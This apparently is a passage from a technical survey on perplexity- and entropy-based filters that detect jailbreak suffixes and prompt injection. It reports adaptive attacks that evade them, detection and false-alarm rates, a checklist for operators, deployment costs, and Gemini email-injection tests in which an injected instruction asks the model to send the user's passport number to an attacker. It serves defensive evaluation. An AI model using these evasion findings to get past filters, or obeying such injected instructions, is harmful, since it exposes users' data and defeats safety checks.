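This is a real reduction, but it comes with many more false alarms. If the filter rejects short prompts at the same rate as natural text, a service that receives a million ordinary prompts would have 50,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that this might not be acceptable in practice.

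The 25% also depends on the model. The usual threshold helped most on Llama-2-7B, so a stricter one might achieve less on other models. Boreiko and colleagues produced prompts for Llama-2-7B at various thresholds and tried them on three GPT models and three large open models. On most of these models, the prompts' success rate stayed high at every threshold, disproportionately so compared with Llama-2-7B. A prompt that passes a strict filter but fails on one model can therefore still work on another, so an operator who changes the chat model has to repeat the test even if the filter stays the same.

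### Bigram counts against self-perplexity

A neural model that reads the whole context might be harder to get past than a table of bigram counts. Boreiko and colleagues compared the two as filters on Llama-2-7B, again with adapted random search and 50 requests. They set both to accept 99.9% of ordinary text and measured the attacker's effort in arithmetic operations.

| Filter | Attack success rate | Median operations | Compared with no filter |
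|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | $3.42 \times 10^{16}$ | 1 |
| Bigram counts | 0.62 | $5.17 \times 10^{16}$ | 1.5 times |
| Self-perplexity in windows | 0.62 | $2.34 \times 10^{17}$ | 6.8 times |

The attack succeeded equally often against both filters but needed about 4.5 times as much computation against the self-perplexity filter. Candidates can be checked against the bigram filter by looking them up in a table, while checking them against the self-perplexity filter requires running the language model.

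The equal success rates are imprecise. With 50 requests, 0.62 means 31 successes, and the 95% range for the true rate is about 48% to 74%. To save computation, Boreiko and colleagues also limited the search against self-perplexity to 10,000 steps, a tenth of the attack's usual limit. A longer search might have succeeded more often, so these results don't show that the two filters are equally strong against an attacker with more time.

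The reported success rate of 0.62 against whole-prompt self-perplexity adds no independent evidence, because it was measured on prompts that had already passed the windowed filter. Every window in those prompts had a perplexity below 5,000, so the average over each whole prompt was also below 5,000, and all of them were bound to pass the whole-prompt threshold of 15,900. A search adapted only to the whole-prompt filter would have had more freedom and might have succeeded more often.

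### False security or useful cost

Boreiko and colleagues argue that self-perplexity creates a false sense of security. If researchers stop an attack's search after a fixed amount of computation, the filter can look robust merely because the search has not finished. In their comparison, a limit of $10^{17}$ operations would have been enough for the typical attack on the bigram filter but not for the typical attack on self-perplexity. Those results alone would make self-perplexity look like the better defence.

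Jain and colleagues argue that a defence has value if it dramatically increases the computation an attack needs. They estimate that existing attacks on language models already take 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on image classifiers. They also regard robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the model and filter as an aspiration, because a company can keep both secret.

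An increase of 4.5 times is not dramatic in this sense. On a processor that sustains $10^{14}$ operations a second, the median attack would take about 9 minutes against bigram counts and 39 minutes against self-perplexity. The extra time might discourage someone who needs a new suffix for each of thousands of requests, but not someone who needs only one. It also makes no difference to anyone who copies a working prompt from the internet. Boreiko and colleagues note that their measure of computation leaves out such attacks.

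The extra computation an attacker needs is therefore a real but small benefit, and papers should report it separately from the detection rate. A statement such as "62% success after a median of $2.34 \times 10^{17}$ operations" lets an operator judge both. A claim that a filter "resists adapted attacks" is hard to interpret without the attacker's computing budget.

### Whether combining scores would help

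Suffixes adapted to one score can still look suspicious under another. For random search on Llama-2-7B, Boreiko and colleagues report these median perplexities in windows of eight tokens:

| Score | Unadapted attack | Attack adapted to bigram counts |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram perplexity | 12,056,473 | 36,045 |
| Llama-2-7B perplexity | 784,487 | 56,338 |

Adapting the suffixes reduced their bigram perplexity more than 300-fold, to just below the threshold of 38,276. Their perplexity under Llama-2 fell only 14-fold, to a median of about 56,000, which was still 11 times the windowed self-perplexity threshold of 5,000. The adapted suffixes used token pairs that occur more often, but the sequences were still improbable under a model that uses the whole context.

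A second filter based on Llama-2's perplexity would therefore probably flag more than half of these prompts. This assumes that the medians describe the worst window in each prompt, which seems likely because the bigram figure is so close to the threshold. The benefit could disappear once attackers learn about the second filter, since an attack adapted to self-perplexity alone already succeeded on 62% of requests.

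If a service flags a prompt when either score is too high, an attacker has to keep both scores low. This cannot make evasion easier as long as neither threshold changes, but it can add false alarms. If each filter flags 0.1% of ordinary prompts, together they flag between 0.1% and 0.2%, depending on how often they flag the same ones. Boreiko and colleagues found that the two perplexities correlate well on natural text, so the overlap may be considerable.

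Testing this would require an attack adapted to both scores. A fair comparison would run three searches on the same requests and model, with one adapted to bigram counts, one to self-perplexity and one to both. The bigram filter, the self-perplexity filter and the combination should each flag the same share of ordinary prompts, so the combination would need slightly looser thresholds. Each search should continue until more computation no longer raises its success rate. Combining the scores would be worthwhile if the third search succeeded against the combination much less often than the other two did against their own filters, but not if all three succeeded about equally often.

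Fifty requests would be too few unless the effect was large. A test that compared the conditions as independent samples would need about 260 requests per condition to detect a fall from 62% to 50% four times out of five, so the 300 HarmBench requests would be enough.

The running sum of entropies could also be combined with other detectors, because it responds to a different effect of the suffix. Alshaalan and Rodrigues warn that attackers may design suffixes that barely change the entropy, and recommend using their detector alongside a classifier based on meaning. Their benchmark has no suffixes adapted to the entropy sum, so its results, like the first GCG results for perplexity filters, apply only to attackers who don't know about the detector.

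### A checklist for a claimed detection rate

Before relying on a published detection rate, an operator should check these points:

1. The test includes attacks adapted to this particular filter, and at least one of them is a strong attack that normally produces unreadable text. Results on fluent attacks are not a substitute.

2. The paper gives the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, measured on whole prompts. A filter that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%.

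3. The paper gives the attack success rate without the filter and without the suffix. Otherwise, a reader can't separate the filter's effect from the model's own refusals, or the suffix's effect from a model that would have complied anyway.

4. Repeated runs show how much the results vary by chance. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, the success rate on one model, Gemma 4, was 0% without a defence and 5% with a perplexity filter that never flagged a prompt. A filter that only blocks prompts cannot cause such an increase, so the difference must have another source, such as variation in the answers or errors by the judge.

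5. People have checked the judge. Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 answers by hand and found that their judge missed 18% of successful attacks and wrongly counted 4% of the other answers as successes. If the true success rate were 50%, this judge would report 43%. LlamaGuard-7B, which missed 52% and wrongly counted 8%, would report 28% for the same answers.

6. The paper states how much computation the attacker used and whether success was still rising when the search stopped. If it was, the result is a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

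7. The test has enough different requests and covers the model that the service uses. Twenty suffixes for each of 50 requests are not equivalent to 1,000 independent attacks.

8. The researchers chose the filter's settings on different attacks from those in the test, preferably from different attack families.

9. The paper states what the filter assumes about attacks and how it should fail if the assumption is wrong. For each of six defences, *Breaking the Assumptions* set down such a prediction before its authors inspected the results. For perplexity filtering, they predicted almost no detections at any threshold on fluent jailbreaks, which is what they found.

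10. The test covers attacks spread over several messages if the service allows conversations. In the same audit, four models refused all 100 single-message attacks, but gave harmful answers in 5% to 76% of conversations that split a request into four messages. A filter that scores each message separately may find nothing improbable in any of them.

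## Running the detector on live traffic

An operator with a tested score and threshold still has to decide which program computes the score and what the service does with a flagged prompt. The second decision largely determines what rate of false alarms is acceptable.

### Where the score comes from

The score can come from the chat model itself, a small separate model or a table of counts.

The chat model processes every token of a prompt before it answers, so it already does most of the computation needed for a perplexity or entropy score. However, the server normally computes token probabilities only at the last position, where the answer begins, and a detector needs them at every position. In LLaMA-2-7B, computing these probabilities uses about 131 million of the model's 6.7 billion weights, so it adds roughly 2% to the arithmetic for each prompt token.

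Memory can be a bigger problem. At 4 bytes each, the probabilities of 32,000 tokens at 2,000 positions take up 256 megabytes, and a 200,000-token vocabulary raises this to 1.6 gigabytes. The server can avoid this by processing a few positions at a time and keeping only each token's surprisal or entropy. If the server caches computation for repeated text, it should cache the scores too, because it won't recompute the probabilities for that text.

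A small separate model needs only the text of the prompt, but it takes longer than one might expect. NVIDIA timed the gpt2-large checks in its NeMo Guardrails library on ten prompts of 5 to 2,048 tokens:

| Setup | Ordinary processor | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
| Separate server | 2,057 ms | 115 ms |
| Inside the guardrails program | 3,227 ms | 157 ms |

For comparison, Alshaalan and Rodrigues measured 0.51 to 0.55 seconds per prompt for LLaMA Guard, a much larger model, on an H100 graphics processor. The hardware and prompts differ, but a perplexity check on an ordinary processor can be slower than a full safety classifier on an H100. A service receiving a million such prompts a day, evenly spread, would need 24 ordinary servers or two graphics processors for the perplexity check if each machine handled one prompt at a time. The smallest GPT-2 has about a sixth of gpt2-large's parameters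 and should be several times faster.

A count table, such as the one in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, also needs only the text and doesn't require a graphics processor. A 200-token prompt requires 199 lookups, which take about 20 microseconds in total at roughly 100 nanoseconds each. This is negligible next to the time the model takes to generate an answer.

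A separate scorer can run while the chat model begins its answer, as long as the service withholds the answer until the score is ready. This hides the scoring delay but wastes some computation on prompts the service then refuses.

### Services that receive only text from an API

Computing a prompt's perplexity requires the probability of each token in the prompt, but a company that uses another firm's model through an API may get back only the text of the answer. Some APIs also return probabilities for the answer's tokens. These could help a detector such as SPD, which examines the start of the answer, but they can't be used to compute the prompt's perplexity.

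Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest estimating uncertainty by sampling repeatedly from such an API, and call this an open challenge. Estimating surprisal this way would take too many samples to be practical. A token with a probability of 1 in 100,000 appears about once in 100,000 samples, so a 60-token prompt could take millions of calls. The API would also have to continue the user's unfinished text instead of answering it.

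The company therefore needs its own scorer. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for a filter that asks a model to grade a prompt from 0 to 9 and uses the scores the model assigns to the ten digits. If the defender can see those scores, the protected model can do the grading. Otherwise, a separate model must.

A separate scoring model may also work for the entropy detector. Alshaalan and Rodrigues gave all six of their models the same user messages, so some models probably scored suffixes that the attacker had optimised against a different model. The detector still worked on all six, but a direct test would have to compare scoring by the target model with scoring by a separate model on the same attacks.

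### What to do with a flagged prompt

A false alarm can block a user's answer entirely or delay it by only a fraction of a second. The last column below gives rough limits for a general chat service, based on these effects rather than on measurements.

| Response | Effect of a false alarm | Tolerable false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The user gets no answer | 0.1% or less |
| Delete the marked text | The answer may ignore part of the request | 0.1% to 1% |
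| Paraphrase the prompt | The answer comes later and may lose details | 1% to 5% |
| Send it to a safety classifier | A short delay, and usually a normal answer | Tens of percent |
| Log it for a person to read | No effect on the answer, but a reviewer's time | About 0.02%, for 200 reviews per million prompts |

Refusal takes the least computation. A service that deletes the marked text instead should tell the user, who may not notice otherwise.

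Paraphrasing means that another model rewrites the prompt before the chat model reads it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes Google's tests of this defense on retrieved emails. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, rewriting every email cut the success rate of Beam Search, an attack that produces unreadable text, from 84.4% to 0%. The success rate of TAP, which produces readable text, fell from 82.4% to 40%. But paraphrasing helped only marginally on Gemini 2.0. It also delays the answer, since the chat model can't start until the new text is ready.

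Paraphrasing did not lower the quality of email summaries in the Gemini 1.5 test, but the researchers warn that it could harm complicated or detailed prompts. The risk is greater when a system paraphrases only the prompts that a perplexity filter flags, because false alarms often contain code, web addresses or identifiers that must stay exactly as written. Such a system also leaves unchanged any fluent attacks that the filter misses.

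A service can avoid most of the perplexity filter's false alarms by refusing a prompt only when a safety classifier also flags it. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard rejected 11 of the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, or 1.37%. The windowed perplexity filters that Jain and colleagues tested flagged an average of 8.87% of AlpacaEval. If both must flag a prompt, the false-alarm rate can't exceed 1.37%, and it would be about 0.12% if their errors were independent. On another set of harmless prompts, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports false-alarm rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service.

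False alarms add up if each filter can refuse on its own. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, combined seven safeguards, including a windowed likelihood filter. They set each adjustable threshold to block 1% of a collection of general instructions, but the rate differed on other harmless text. The full stack wrongly refused 83% of harmless test prompts, more than the 60% they had predicted from measuring the safeguards separately, so an operator has to measure false alarms on the complete system. Many of the test prompts were chosen to resemble harmful ones, so the rate on ordinary traffic should be lower.

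Logging flagged prompts doesn't directly affect the user's answer, but it creates a privacy risk. Randomly generated access keys have high perplexity, so the log will tend to collect them. The operator should restrict access to the log and delete entries after review.

### A gate in front of LLaMA Guard

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the classifier option with their entropy detector, which adds up rises in entropy with CUSUM. The system sent a prompt to LLaMA Guard for classification only if the prompt's highest sum reached a threshold. It treated all other prompts as harmless.

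The test stream had 17,297 prompts, of which 724 (4.2%) were attacks with optimised suffixes. At the threshold with the best F1, the gate cut calls to LLaMA Guard 1 by 22.3% and calls to LLaMA Guard 2 by 16.7%. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also looked for the threshold that saved the most calls while keeping the same F1 to two decimal places. That threshold raised the savings to 42.2% and 33.8%.

The table shows these higher-saving settings, along with settings for the perplexity gates chosen by the same rule. It gives only the best window length for each guard.

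| Guard | Gate | Precision | Recall | F1 | Calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1 | None | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0% |
| LLaMA Guard 1 | Entropy sum | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 42.2% |
| LLaMA Guard 1 | 5-token windows | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 18.2% |
| LLaMA Guard 1 | Whole-prompt perplexity | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.0% |
| LLaMA Guard 2 | None | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0% |
| LLaMA Guard 2 | Entropy sum | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 33.8% |
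| LLaMA Guard 2 | 10-token windows | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 13.5% |
| LLaMA Guard 2 | Whole-prompt perplexity | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.2% |

With LLaMA Guard 1, the entropy gate avoided 7,301 calls at 0.55 seconds each, saving about 67 minutes out of 2.6 hours of processing. It still sent about 56% of ordinary prompts to the guard. That false-alarm rate would be far too high for a filter that refuses prompts, but here a false alarm only adds computation.

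An attack that the gate misses never reaches the classifier, so the system's recall can't exceed the gate's. In the main benchmark, the entropy sum caught about 84% of attacks at its best-F1 threshold. If it forwarded the same share here and LLaMA Guard 1 caught 85% of those, the system would catch only about 71% of attacks. A gate therefore needs a much lower threshold than a detector that works alone.

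Even at the low threshold in this test, recall fell from 0.85 to 0.82, so the system missed about 20 attacks that LLaMA Guard 1 would have caught. F1 still rose slightly because it weights missed attacks and false alarms equally, and there were about 45 fewer false alarms. An operator who cares more about missed attacks should first limit the share of attacks the gate may miss, then see how many calls it saves.

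The test stream favours the entropy gate. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose ordinary prompts with about three times the perplexity of fluent attacks, so whole-prompt perplexity saved only 8 calls with LLaMA Guard 1 and 27 with LLaMA Guard 2. The perplexity gates might do better on simpler English traffic.

Every attack in the stream also had a suffix. LLaMA Guard can recognise a plain harmful request or a handwritten jailbreak from its meaning, but a suffix detector is not designed to flag these prompts and forward them. On a real service, the gate could therefore keep many dangerous prompts from LLaMA Guard, and the reported recall would not include these misses. The operator can check for them by running LLaMA Guard on a random sample of the prompts that the gate did not forward.

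The arrangement also helps an attacker, who can get past the system by fooling either the gate or the guard. If either could block a prompt alone, the attacker would have to fool both, but the service would save no guard calls and would have more false alarms.

### Text retrieved from emails and documents

The Gemini tests concerned prompt injection through retrieved material. In the main scenario for the perplexity filter, the user asks Gemini to summarise the latest email, which contains an instruction to send the user's passport number to the attacker. An attack succeeds only if Gemini makes the correct function call to send the number.

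The filter scored only the retrieved email, either as a whole or in windows, and flagged it if its perplexity was too high. To estimate false alarms, the researchers combined each of their 1,000 spam emails with 10 different user prompts. They did not adapt the attacks to the filter.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the filter caught roughly 70% of Beam Search attacks but none from TAP or Actor Critic, which also writes readable text. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, another table in the paper lists the same detection rate with a 0% false-alarm rate, so the exact false-alarm rate is uncertain. At a 0.56% false-alarm rate, the filter also caught 90% of Beam Search attacks developed on Gemma 2, an open model, and then used against Gemini 1.5 Pro.

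The researchers expect the filter to work only on unreadable attacks, and warn that no single threshold and window length may suit every topic.

Retrieved text differs from a typed suffix in several ways that affect the design of a filter:

- The service knows which text came from outside, so it can score that text separately and avoid dilution by the user's request. Within an email, though, the hostile string can be anywhere, which makes it harder for a detector that expects a suffix at the end.

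- The user is normally innocent. If the service refuses the whole request, anyone who sends an email full of gibberish can stop the user's mailbox summary. It is better to leave out the flagged email and tell the user.

- Removing the unreadable part may not make the rest safe. A chat model is likely to refuse a plain request for dangerous information, but an instruction to forward an email can look perfectly legitimate.

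- Emails contain signatures, tracking links and quoted messages, so a threshold set on chat prompts may not suit them.

Asking Gemini whether the text contained an injection worked better than the perplexity filter. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, this check caught 91.3% to 99.4% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, with no false alarms on the spam emails. On Pro, it caught at least 98.7%, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. The check requires another model call, but it also works on readable attacks.

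Another classifier, based on ShieldGemma, flagged 82.1% of the harmless emails on Flash. The researchers think this happened because ShieldGemma is trained to detect content that violates safety policies, and spam often resembles such content. A second stage can raise far more false alarms than the perplexity filter before it.

Later Gemini models reduce the filter's value further. The table compares the filter's detection rates on Gemini 1.5 Flash with the success of attacks on two later Flash models in the email and passport scenario. The later models had no external defences, and the attacks on Gemini 2.5 were adapted to that model.

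| Attack | Caught by the filter, Gemini 1.5 | Attack success, Gemini 2.0 | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 75% | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Actor Critic | 0% | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| TAP | 0% | 99.8% | 53.6% |

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of attacks and safe responses. The filter could detect only one of the attacks, and that attack rarely worked after the training. Both readable attacks remained a serious threat, so a perplexity filter would add little protection to Gemini 2.5 in this scenario. On Gemini 2.0, in a similar scenario with calendar events, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time with a filter set to a 1% false-alarm rate.

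### The heuristics in NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's open-source library for adding checks around a chat model. As of June 2026, its documentation lists the two gpt2-large rules described earlier. The length rule flags a prompt if its length divided by its perplexity exceeds 89.79, and the prefix and suffix rule flags a prompt if its beginning or end has a perplexity above 1,845.65. If the program counts length in characters, a 2,000-character prompt with a perplexity of 20 scores 100, so the length rule would flag it.

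An operator has to turn on the heuristics in the configuration file. In NVIDIA's *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, a tutorial for the library, a flagged prompt gets a fixed refusal without any language-model calls. NVIDIA presents the heuristics as a faster and cheaper alternative to asking a language model whether each prompt is safe.

The default length rule raises far too many false alarms for a service that refuses flagged prompts. On a million ordinary prompts like those in NVIDIA's data, it would flag about 74,400, while the prefix and suffix rule would flag about 400. NVIDIA found that some apparent false alarms were mislabelled prompts. An operator who wants only the prefix and suffix rule can set the length threshold so high that almost no prompt reaches it.

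The speed also depends on the setup. According to NVIDIA's code reference, *nemoguardrails.library.jailbreak_detection.heuristics.checks*, gpt2-large runs on the CPU by default, where the checks took at least two seconds on average. NVIDIA recommends running the checks on a separate server in production and inside the main program only for testing. A busy service would probably also need to run the model on a GPU.

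### Tests from 2026

NVIDIA's detection rate for suffixes comes from GCG prompts, so it provides little evidence about newer attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a similar filter, with 16-token windows, against an attack that searched for combinations of fluent sentences and took the filter into account. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 74% of requests to Vicuna-7B. The filter did not measurably change that rate, but a guard model reduced it to 3%. A second attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, succeeded 19% of the time against the guard.

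Vicuna-7B dates from 2023, so this result shows how the filter handles a newer attack but not how much protection it adds to a current model. *Breaking the Assumptions* reports that the perplexity detector never flagged a fluent jailbreak, while a separate token-ratio rule filtered out 803 of the 3,000 records. The audit attributes the detector's failure to using it on the wrong kind of attack, since its designers built it to catch unreadable text.
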